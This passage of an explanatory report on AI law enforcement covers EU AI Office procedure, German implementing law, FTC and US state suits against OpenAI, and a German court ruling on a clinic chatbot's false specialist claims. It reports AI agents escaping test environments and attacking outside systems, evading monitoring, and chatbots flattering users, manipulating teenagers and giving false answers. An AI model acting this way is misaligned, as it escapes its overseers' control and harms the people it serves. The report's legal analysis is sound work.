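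Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act, confirms that the law covers companies that offer AI in the EU wherever they are based. But inspectors can only enter premises in the EU, such as a sales office in Dublin. If the engineers who trained the model work in San Francisco, the AI Office has to rely on orders to produce documents and the threat of fines to get their files.

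If the AI Office suspects a breach, it can open an investigation and send the company its preliminary findings. It can then order the company to comply within a reasonable period. The company must describe what it has done, so someone has the task of checking, which no one had in Moffatt's case. The company can instead offer commitments. The AI Office can make these binding, and it can reopen the case if the company breaks them or supplied misleading information.

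Article 99 caps fines for systems at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, and at €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, including breaches of the transparency duties. For large companies, the higher amount applies. The AI Office can also impose periodic penalties on a company that refuses to submit to an investigation or answer a request, and it can reclaim the cost of its work if it finds non-compliance. For a chatbot that deceives people, a periodic penalty might be more effective than a fine because the cost grows with every day of delay.

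The Commission is still writing some of the procedural rules. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six kinds of investigative step would restart the period, up to a limit of ten years. The Commission planned to adopt the rules in the last quarter of 2026. The rules should stop companies from escaping a fine by dragging out a case, but they put no comparable pressure on the Commission to finish quickly.

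### National authorities, with Germany as the example

National authorities can request documents, evaluate AI systems and impose fines. They also have the powers of EU product safety law, including the power to buy samples under a cover identity. An inspector could use this power to pose as an ordinary customer and record a chatbot's answers. Such mystery shopping is probably the most practical way for a regulator to find out what a chatbot says when the company is unaware of the inspection.

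Many states were slow to set up these authorities. The deadline was 2 August 2025, but by March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 member states, according to Marcelin. Some of the others may have named an authority without completing the formalities. Still, the list suggests that in much of the EU a person with a complaint would have struggled to find out where to send it.

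Germany's implementing law, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), came almost a year late. It dates from 22 July 2026 and appeared in the federal law gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt, six days later. The main authority is the Bundesnetzagentur, which also regulates telecommunications and energy networks. The financial regulator BaFin supervises AI systems directly connected with regulated financial services. The authorities responsible for products such as medical devices remain responsible for them when they contain AI. The federal states supervise their own public bodies, as well as media companies that use AI for journalism or advertising.

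The law creates a separate chamber within the Bundesnetzagentur for sensitive uses, such as law enforcement, migration and the courts. The chamber is legally independent and takes no instructions, but its three members are the agency's own president and vice-presidents. It must report to parliament every year.

The German law lets authorities do some checks remotely through programming interfaces and bring in outside technical helpers, which is sensible for software that may run on servers in another country. Authorities have less power over public bodies, which they cannot fine. The Bundesnetzagentur also needs the finance ministry's agreement before it acts against a federal tax authority that uses AI to administer taxes. If they do not agree in time, the ministry takes over the case. A case about a false answer from a tax office's chatbot could therefore go to the ministry responsible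 for that office.

### High-risk rules postponed

The amending regulation postponed the Act's most extensive rules on AI systems, which require providers of high-risk systems to meet standards including accuracy, human oversight and risk management. These rules were to apply from 2 August 2026, but now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, education and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The recitals on EUR-Lex attribute the delay to missing technical standards and to governments' lateness in establishing national authorities.

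If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a type of high-risk system before the new dates, it can generally keep selling that type without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This gives providers a reason to launch early and avoid significant changes. Software providers may find this hard to exploit because they update their products often, although a small update does not necessarily count as a significant change.

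The delay matters more for an AI system that interviews job applicants than for a general chatbot, which usually isn't high-risk. Until December 2027, applicants treated unfairly by an AI interview system have to rely mainly on discrimination and data protection law.

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers normally have up to 15 days after learning of the incident, ten days if someone has died and two days for the most widespread cases. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk have been postponed, so this duty probably has little practical effect before the end of 2027. Article 55 already requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office. A companion chatbot on a smaller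 model may fall under neither article, even if a user comes to serious harm.

### What a complaint can and cannot achieve

Under Article 85, anyone with reason to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, even if they are neither a victim nor a user of the system. For example, a nurse, a journalist or a competitor could complain that a clinic's chatbot poses as a human. The AI Office can act on such complaints about the systems it supervises. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office has also set up its own complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build products on somebody else's model.

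The authority must take a complaint into account in its work and handle it under its own procedures, but Article 85 does not entitle the complainant to an investigation, a decision or compensation. Under the GDPR, by contrast, complainants have a right to updates and can go to court if the data protection authority fails to deal with their case.

The German law also makes the Bundesnetzagentur a central complaints office, with a complaints system that must be accessible and easy to use. If another market surveillance authority is responsible, the Bundesnetzagentur must forward the complaint to it and tell the complainant, so people don't have to work out whether BaFin is responsible for a bank's chatbot. The provision on the complaints office does not give complainants a right to learn how the case ended.

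A national authority is in a much stronger position than a citizen. If it suspects a breach by a company under the AI Office's supervision, it can formally ask the AI Office to act. The AI Office must reply within four months and give reasons if it declines. A complainant with good evidence against a major chatbot may do best to persuade the national authority to make the request, although the authority does not have to agree.

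### The first four months

Before August 2026, the AI Office worked cooperatively with model providers, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers. The tone then became more formal. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff when the new powers took effect.

In late August, probably on the 24th, the AI Office sent its first requests for information to more than 30 providers. Mätzler gives that date. A Chinese legal commentary, 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), gives 29 August in its summary, but according to its main text, that was the day Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests.

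According to the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web (*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026), the requests followed two tracks. One covered the safety and risks of the most advanced models. The other covered copyright and transparency, and was aimed especially at providers that had stayed out of voluntary talks or had not published summaries of their training data. The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the new rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct. The title probably gives model providers little protection, since Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with an Article 91 request.

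The unit has 36 evaluators for more than 30 providers, or roughly one per company. Other AI Office staff can read documents, and outside experts can help with tests. But a serious evaluation of a single large model could occupy a whole team for months, so most providers can expect to receive letters rather than have their models tested. The amending regulation requires the AI Office to have adequate resources, subject to the normal EU budget procedure, so the office's size will depend on later negotiations.

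In the most prominent cases, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing in the summer of 2026 left their test environments and entered the systems of outside organisations without permission. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report recounted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). According to Uuk, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

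By 6 December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that investigations could begin that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. California had already sued OpenAI over one of the incidents in November.

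The AI Office sent its first requests three weeks after it gained its powers, which is fast by GDPR standards. The reported questions cover security, outside evaluation, the monitoring of how models are used, and copyright. There is little sign that the office is looking into whether chatbots deceive or manipulate the people they talk to. This focus is understandable for a small office after an alarming summer, but it means there is almost no evidence so far about how the office would enforce a behavioural standard.

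### Does the Act cover tests before release?

The companies may have a strong defence. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development from the Act until a model or system is placed on the market or put into service. The lawyers Constantin cites argue that this exemption covers both incidents because they happened during testing.

The Act's definitions support the reading, set out by 虎嗅网, that the duties to evaluate a model, report incidents and keep it secure begin only when the model is released. The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. On this reading, a model that its developer never meant to release would stay outside the Act, however much damage it did during a test.

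People familiar with the Commission's plans, however, told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to Stanciuc. Article 55 supports this reading because it requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would have little purpose if everything before release were exempt. Article 2(8) also does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase was probably meant for planned trials and is a poor fit for an agent that leaves a closed test against its developer's wishes.

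Much may depend on which models were involved. According to Stan, one of the two OpenAI models was the company's flagship. If that model was already available in the EU at the time, OpenAI could hardly claim it had not yet reached the market. OpenAI could still argue that the test itself was research, but its duty to manage the released model's risks would continue during the test.

For an unreleased model, the Act's wording better supports the lawyers' position. The Commission would have a stronger case if it investigated how the companies manage the risks of the models they already sell, and used the incidents as evidence. A company whose test environment fails badly may also have overestimated the safeguards around its products. But the Commission would need to prove a connection between the test failure and the product safeguards, which is harder than proving that an agent escaped.

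The duties for model providers have applied since August 2025, but Article 101 on fines has applied only since 2 August 2026, and OpenAI disclosed its incident in July. The companies could argue that the Commission may not fine them for anything they did before 2 August. Even if they are right, the Commission could still demand changes to practices that continue today.

Legislators could settle the question by regulating development directly. 虎嗅网 cites an Illinois law that explicitly covers development, although the main disclosure duties in Illinois and California still begin with deployment. The dispute doesn't affect chatbots already on sale in the EU, because the exemption ends when they reach the market.

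### Would this work better than the GDPR?

Central supervision should prevent some of the problems that have slowed GDPR enforcement. A company cannot take a case away from the AI Office by opening an office in another member state, as happened with Italy's OpenAI case. The AI Office also does not have to wait for objections from 26 other national regulators. It can build one team of specialists, which is more realistic than expecting every small country to hire engineers who can test the largest models.

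Collecting fines should also be easier. Unlike an appeal in Ireland, an appeal to the EU's courts doesn't normally suspend the decision. In competition cases, companies often provide a bank guarantee while they appeal, which secures the money, though it may take years to arrive.

The benefits don't extend to most systems under national supervision. The same customer service chatbot may be supervised by an active authority in one country and an understaffed one in another. If it misleads customers in both, the outcome could depend on where they live.

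Centralisation also makes enforcement depend on one institution's priorities. If the AI Office does not act against a large chatbot under the AI Act, no national authority can do so in its place. By contrast, Italy's data protection authority could order ChatGPT's suspension in 2023 without waiting for any other regulator. Data protection authorities and consumer bodies can still enforce their own laws, but those cover different behaviour.

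The GDPR guarantees data protection authorities complete independence, but the AI Office is part of the Commission, which also promotes the European AI industry and conducts trade policy. According to Uuk, the Commission was questioning two American companies in November 2026 while seeking American support for a global agreement on AI. Nothing indicates that diplomacy has influenced these cases.

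The lack of a private right of action makes this dependence worse. A group like noyb can sue a data protection authority that fails to act, but under the AI Act it can only complain and has no right to an answer. The Act also gives an injured person no claim for damages, although Sierek's analysis of the EU cases suggests that national law may provide one.

There are good reasons to leave some questions to officials, since a private claimant has no access to a model's source code, and hundreds of courts would probably reach conflicting views on whether a company had assessed a systemic risk properly. These reasons are much weaker for the duty to disclose that a chatbot is an AI, because a judge can tell from a transcript whether the chatbot disclosed it, and the person who was deceived usually has one. Under the Act, the one alternative to enforcement by officials is a representative action,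 which qualified entities can bring over breaches that harm consumers as a group.

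## What have consumer protection agencies and state attorneys general done about chatbots?

US states went to court while the AI Office was still sending letters, and by late November 2026 at least ten of them had sued OpenAI. They rely mainly on consumer protection laws, most of which long predate chatbots.

### How an old ban covers a new product

Every US state has its own version of Section 5 of the FTC Act, the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices. The state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, can usually enforce that law by investigating companies, demanding documents and suing on the public's behalf. These laws can apply to chatbots without mentioning AI because they cover what a business does to its customers, whatever technology it uses.

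A company can break consumer protection laws by making a false claim about its product. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software uses generative AI to summarise patients' records for hospital staff. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Texas alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but it agreed to explain how it calculates such figures and to warn hospitals about potentially harmful uses.

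The state can also sue a company for breaking a safety promise. For example, a company might tell parents that its chatbot never discusses methods of self-harm with teenagers, when transcripts show that it often does.

The ban on unfair practices goes further because it applies even when a company has made no promise. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Suppose a companion chatbot responds with pleas to stay whenever lonely teenagers try to log off. The state could probably show that a 13-year-old cannot be expected to resist this. Proving substantial injury would be harder, and showing that the harm outweighs the comfort other users get from the chatbot would be harder still.

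### The FTC has mostly policed marketing

The FTC's best-known AI cases fall into two unequal groups:

| Company | Year | What the FTC alleged | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rite Aid | 2023 | Face recognition wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves | Behaviour |
| DoNotPay | 2024 | The company never tested whether its "robot lawyer" matched a human one | Marketing |
| Ascend Ecom | 2024 | False promises of income from AI-run online shops | Marketing |
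| Ecommerce Empire Builders | 2024 | False promises of income from AI-run online shops | Marketing |
| FBA Machine | 2024 | False promises of income from AI-run online shops | Marketing |
| Rytr | 2024 | A writing tool produced fake customer reviews | Behaviour |
| Evolv | 2024 | Exaggerated claims about an AI weapons scanner | Marketing |
| accessiBe | 2025 | Exaggerated claims that an AI tool made websites accessible | Marketing |
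| Workado | 2025 | An AI-text detector advertised as 98% accurate scored 53% in a test | Marketing |

Seven of these nine cases concern marketing and two concern what a system did. The list isn't complete, but it gives a fair idea of which cases the agency tends to bring. Marketing cases are easier to bring because the advertisement is public and the company must have evidence for its claims. For example, the FTC could show that Workado's claim of 98% accuracy was wrong without finding out how its detector worked.

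The FTC's case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, shows how the agency can act on an AI system's behaviour. Rite Aid's cameras matched customers against a database of suspected shoplifters, and employees followed, searched or accused people whom the system had confused with someone else. The FTC treated this as an unfair practice because Rite Aid had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The settlement banned the company from using face recognition for security in its shops for five years. Because the order applied to Rite Aid as a deployer, it did not restrict other shops that used similar software.

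Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with a feature for customer reviews. According to the FTC's complaint, a subscriber could type in a few words and get a review full of details the subscriber had never supplied. The FTC argued that Rytr was giving its customers the means to deceive others. The commissioners approved the case three to two, and the final order of December 2024 barred Rytr from selling any service dedicated to writing reviews.

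A year later the FTC set the order aside. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, the agency had to review past orders that might burden AI innovation. It held that its complaint had not described a breach of the law, reasoning in part that the potential for misuse alone does not make a tool unlawful. By then the agency's chairman was Andrew Ferguson, who had voted against the case in 2024.

The objection has some merit, because the complaint did not identify any fake review that a Rytr customer had posted, and an honest customer might use the tool for a first draft. But the facts were the same in both decisions, and the FTC's majority had changed between them. Any company that accepts an FTC order now has some reason to hope that the next administration will lift it.

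The FTC's sanctions are also weaker than its reputation suggests. It generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of Section 5. It must first obtain an order, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of that order. In 2021 the Supreme Court removed the FTC's quickest way to win refunds for consumers.

### Two inquiries into chatbots

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies test for harm to children and teenagers, how they make money from engagement and what they tell parents. The FTC used its power to study an industry, which lets it compel answers without accusing any company of wrongdoing. Such a study can lead to a report or a case, but it doesn't have to.

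A second inquiry came closer to enforcement. The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers (Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), citing television reports). It had opened the investigation that summer. In October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). In subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, the agency asked for marketing materials and internal documents (International Business Times' *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026)).

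The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is comparing what the companies promised with what they knew. That would fit its record and let it deal with frontier models without deciding how safe a model has to be. Section 5 provides no technical standard for deciding that.

### From letters to lawsuits

State attorneys general began with warnings. In September 2025, after the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI over his suicide, California's Rob Bonta and Delaware's Kathy Jennings wrote to the company about the safety of young users. They had unusual leverage because both oversaw OpenAI's plans to change its corporate structure. OpenAI's board chair replied that the company was "fully committed" to addressing their concerns, SHOOTonline reported.

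Later that month Bonta said he was "encouraged" by a talk with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and by the company's actions (Bloomberg Law, *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms*, 2025). In October he announced that OpenAI had made concessions in negotiations over its restructuring, including a commitment to prioritise safety (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). That December, 42 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and a dozen other companies about "sycophantic and delusional" answers, which flatter users or confirm their false beliefs. They asked for independent audits and procedures for reporting harmful answers. The letter had no legal force, but it made it harder for the companies to say later that they hadn't known of the problem.

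Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026. Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on 1 June. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, accused the company of marketing ChatGPT to children while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings, according to a statement from his office. The suit has ten counts, names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally and seeks up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land (2026)). Florida combined claims under its consumer law with negligence, strict liability for defective products, fraud and public nuisance, so it could lose on several claims and still win the case. It has also asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

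On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that the suits share the same lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe and trustworthy when they were harmful. The alleged harms include encouragement of suicide, help with violence, dangerous medical advice, support for delusions and poor tax advice.

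The states also challenge ChatGPT's design, arguing that its flattery and imitation of human emotion manipulate users and make them dependent. They accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. Arizona adds that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal matters with their parents, according to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*.

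OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT, including break reminders and safeguards that reduce teenagers' exposure to content about self-harm and violence, and that it would continue to improve the model. It also said that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. That average can include a few who spend many hours on it, and the states worry about those users most. Still, a few terrible conversations among billions do not prove that the company lied when it called the product safe. The courts will have to decide how rare failures must be for a company to call its product safe.

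The states suing OpenAI have a recent success to imitate. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, settling claims by nearly every state. Forty-two attorneys general had sued Meta in 2023, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), so the settlement took about three years. At that pace, the October suits would end in late 2029, long after OpenAI had replaced the models they describe. Nine state courts are now set to consider similar claims in parallel, which gives the states several chances to win but could also leave OpenAI with conflicting orders about one product.

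### California v. OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the AI agents that attacked the platform Hugging Face in July during a security test. Fifteen states had demanded explanations from OpenAI in August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California served a subpoena on 30 September. Bonta's office had also sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter over sexual images from its chatbot Grok.

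One of the two old laws California relies on is its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The attorney general can use it even when no competitor is involved. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured customers and the public that it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight. It alleges that OpenAI in fact removed protections from experimental models, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

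California also calls OpenAI's testing a public nuisance, an interference with a right that many people share. States originally used public nuisance law against blocked roads and foul smells. California's courts have since accepted its use against companies that promoted lead paint for homes, but a California judge rejected its use against opioid manufacturers in 2021. The state argues that anyone with an internet-connected computer could be at risk from the next escape. This claim is broad, and a court may well hesitate to treat a possible future attack as a public nuisance.

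OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). California also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. If more than 50 incidents did go undisclosed to the public, the case for deception depends on how serious they were and what OpenAI had said about them.

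The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. It also seeks restitution, the surrender of any profits from the practices and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The penalty depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations:

- one violation for each of 80 incidents: 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000
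- one violation for each of a million customers who saw a misleading safety claim: 1,000,000 × 2 × $2,500 = $5 billion

The figure of a million customers is hypothetical, and the judge can impose less than the $2,500 maximum. But the total can still be large. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, calculated by counting individual misleading communications about its pelvic mesh implants.

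OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Other labs' problems are no defence if OpenAI misled people about its own, but they are a good argument for an industry-wide rule, which a judgment against one company cannot provide. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

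The case has one clear advantage over a case under the EU AI Act. California's Unfair Competition Law has no exemption for research and testing, so the state doesn't have to show that the escaped agents ran on a released model. But the case is less helpful to people who talk to chatbots, because an order about isolated test environments would not stop ChatGPT from giving dangerous medical advice, the subject of the other states' suits.

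### Laws that only the state can enforce

California also has a law for the most advanced models. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation. Employees can sue a company that retaliates against them for reporting dangers.

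New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows a similar model. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and private individuals cannot sue under the act.

Both laws therefore depend on an attorney general willing to use them. The title page of California's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, not SB 53. One reason may be that SB 53 defines critical incidents narrowly. For example, a loss of control counts when it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported injuries from the Hugging Face attack.

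### Washington against the states

The federal government has tried several times to override state AI laws, a step known as pre-emption. A budget bill would have banned enforcement of such laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban. Supporters of pre-emption tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill. Thirty-six attorneys general from both parties objected in a letter to Congress (California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025)), and Congress passed the bill without the provision.

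In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened some states' broadband funding and told the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state rules on AI output. The FTC published a proposed policy statement in July 2026 and asked for comments, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026).

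Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that the FTC warns in a proposal that companies may be deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's output to comply with laws in Colorado and other states. The FTC reasons that users expect the model's most accurate answer but get one changed to fit a state's policy. A company could then face a state penalty if it doesn't adjust its model and a federal case if it does.

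The argument is weak as a general rule. Developers steer every commercial chatbot, for example to keep it from giving instructions for suicide, and few customers expect anything else. A company could avoid deceiving anyone by disclosing the adjustment. An executive order or a policy statement also cannot override a state law, because that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. The threat may still discourage smaller states from passing new AI laws. It has much less effect on the suits against OpenAI, because most of their claims are based on general consumer law.

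### A promise in place of a fine: DeepSeek in Italy

European consumer agencies can act on the same kind of legal basis. Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, also enforces the ban on misleading commercial practices. In June 2025 it opened a case against the Chinese company DeepSeek, alleging that it did not warn users clearly enough that its chatbot could produce false answers. The AGCM objected to the lack of a clear warning, which customers might need when deciding whether to rely on the service. It did not argue that the false answers were themselves illegal.

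DeepSeek offered commitments, and in January 2026 the AGCM announced that it had made them binding and closed the case without a fine or a finding of a breach. The company promised to make its warnings clearer and more prominent, including in Italian, and to work to reduce false answers. It had 120 days to report to the AGCM on how it had carried out the commitments. If it broke them, the AGCM could reopen the case and impose a fine of up to €10 million.

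The case took about seven months, compared with more than six years for Ireland's inquiry into Google's location data. The deadline also meant someone had to check compliance. But a warning is a modest remedy, because it leaves users to spot errors and a company can display it without changing the model. Oddly, one authority negotiated better warnings for DeepSeek's users while the Italian data protection authority's ban on the service was still in force.

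### Strong powers, changeable priorities

Attorneys general can demand internal documents, ask for orders that change a product and seek penalties big enough to matter to a very large company. The laws they enforce cover new conduct even if legislators haven't specifically defined it. They have also moved quickly. Florida sued less than four years after ChatGPT's launch, while Europe's data protection authorities have not yet issued a final decision on the launch that has survived in court.

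Whether agencies and attorneys general use these powers is largely a political choice. The president appoints the FTC's commissioners, and voters elect the attorney general in most states. Seven of the eight states that sued in October have Republican attorneys general, while California's is a Democrat. Officials in both parties are concerned about chatbots, but the parties may want different things from the same company. An FTC that treats steering a model's answers as deception could conflict with a state that demands stronger filters.

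Elected officials also have good reason to choose famous defendants and sympathetic victims. ChatGPT has nearly half of the American chatbot market, according to the states' suits, so a case against OpenAI can protect many people at once. A small companion app with 50,000 users may never receive a subpoena, even if it is more dangerous to each user.

The FTC has lost support quickly before. In 1978 it proposed limits on television advertising of sugary foods to children. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) describes how the Washington Post's editorial board mocked the agency as a "great national nanny" and Congress cut back its powers. State enforcement is less exposed to such a reversal because each state can act separately. If a new attorney general in Iowa drops the case against OpenAI, seven almost identical suits will remain.

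## How do consumer associations get a chatbot corrected?

A German consumer association has already won an injunction against a beauty clinic over a chatbot's false answers, while American states are still waiting for the first rulings in their suits against OpenAI. The German case began with a letter claiming €260.

Each of Germany's 16 states has a Verbraucherzentrale, a consumer advice centre that also takes companies to court. Their umbrella organisation, the vzbv, has another 29 member associations, according to Landgericht Köln's *33 O 120/24* (2026), a judgment in one of the vzbv's cases. These associations can act without first finding a victim. The unfair competition law (UWG) bans misleading business practices, and a separate statute on injunctions lets registered associations sue over breaches of consumer protection laws. Competitors can also use the UWG.

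### From a letter to a fine

The German procedure has six steps, and most of them become necessary only if the company resists:

1. The association collects proof. For a chatbot, this means a record of the exact questions and answers.
2. It sends a warning letter (*Abmahnung*), which describes the breach, sets a deadline and encloses an undertaking for the company to sign. It can also claim a flat sum for the cost of the letter.
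3. If the company signs, it promises to stop and to pay a penalty for each culpable repeat. The promise is a contract, so the penalty normally goes to the association.
4. If the company refuses, the association can sue for an injunction. Since October 2023 many of these suits have started in a Higher Regional Court, which usually hears appeals, so the parties skip a stage.
5. If the association wins, the court orders the company to stop and threatens a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach. It can also threaten the company's directors with detention.
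6. If the company breaks the order, the association asks the court to impose the fine, which goes to the state.

German courts presume that a company that has broken the law once will do so again. The company can remove this presumption by signing an undertaking to pay a penalty if it repeats the violation. Repairing the fault isn't normally enough, because the company could undo the repair a month later without paying anything. The rule suits chatbots well, since a new model or supplier can easily bring back an old error.

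Signing an undertaking can still be risky for a company, because it normally has no end date and the parties may later disagree about whether the company broke it. OLG Bamberg's *Hinweis v. 24.10.2025* (2025) concerns a dispute over a penalty for allegedly breaking an undertaking, in a case about labelling influencer advertising. The court said it intended to reject the defendant's appeal.

### Three questions about Dr Rick and Dr Nick

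Aesthetify GmbH, based in Recklinghausen, offers beauty treatments such as Botox injections. Its two managing directors are doctors who appear in public as "Dr. Rick und Dr. Nick". Neither has completed specialist training. The company's website never claimed otherwise, but its chatbot did, according to the judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the North Rhine-Westphalia consumer advice centre that brought the case.

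| Question on 3 April 2025 | Title in the chatbot's answer | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Are Rick and Nick specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery? | Specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery | Neither doctor had the qualification |
| Which specialist title do they have? | Specialists in aesthetic medicine | The title does not exist |
| Are Rick and Nick specialists? | Specialists in aesthetic treatments | The title does not exist |

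Each answer ended by offering to arrange an appointment.

On 10 April the association sent a warning letter with an undertaking for Aesthetify to sign by 24 April, and claimed €260 in costs. The company had the chatbot switched off at once and later brought it back with two changes. Its prompt, the written instructions given to a language model, now required a neutral reply to any question containing "Facharzt", the German word for a medical specialist. A filter also removed the word from the chatbot's output.

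In a letter of 23 April, Aesthetify admitted that the answers were false and blamed a regrettable technical oversight. But it did not sign the undertaking or pay the €260, and it let a second deadline pass on 12 May. The association sued, and the company received the claim on 10 June. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled for the association on every point (case 4 UKl 3/25).

The letter got the chatbot corrected almost immediately, but it took another 13 months to legally bind the company to keep it that way. Aesthetify could have ended the matter in April 2025 by paying €260 and promising not to repeat the claims. It now has to pay the €260 with interest, plus the costs of the lawsuit, and faces a fine if it culpably repeats the claims.

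The repair was also fairly crude, because a filter that suppresses "Facharzt" presumably keeps the chatbot from mentioning true titles as well as false ones. Aesthetify had advertised genuine specialist titles held by its other doctors, some of whom had since left. The court did not have to decide whether the filter was good for patients, because the association had asked the court only to stop the false claims.

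### Why the court treated the answers as the clinic's own

The UWG covers conduct that promotes a company's own business or another company's. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot's answers were not its conduct, because the system worked autonomously and no human had decided what it would say.

The court replied that conduct includes the use of technical tools. It relied on a 2021 ruling by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, about software that assembled contracts from users' entries. No human decided on the individual document in that case either, but the Federal Court attributed the result to the company behind the software. The Hamm judges acknowledged that the contract software used text written by people, while a chatbot may compose its own sentences. They found this difference unimportant because both companies had chosen to run their systems, which then worked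 without human involvement.

The repair became evidence of control because, if Aesthetify could stop the false answers with an instruction and a filter, it had decisive influence over how the chatbot communicated with customers. Refusing to fix a chatbot would still be a poor strategy, even though this reasoning seems to punish a company for a quick repair. Each further false answer could be another breach, and the company would still have chosen to put the chatbot on its website.

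The company's other defences also failed:

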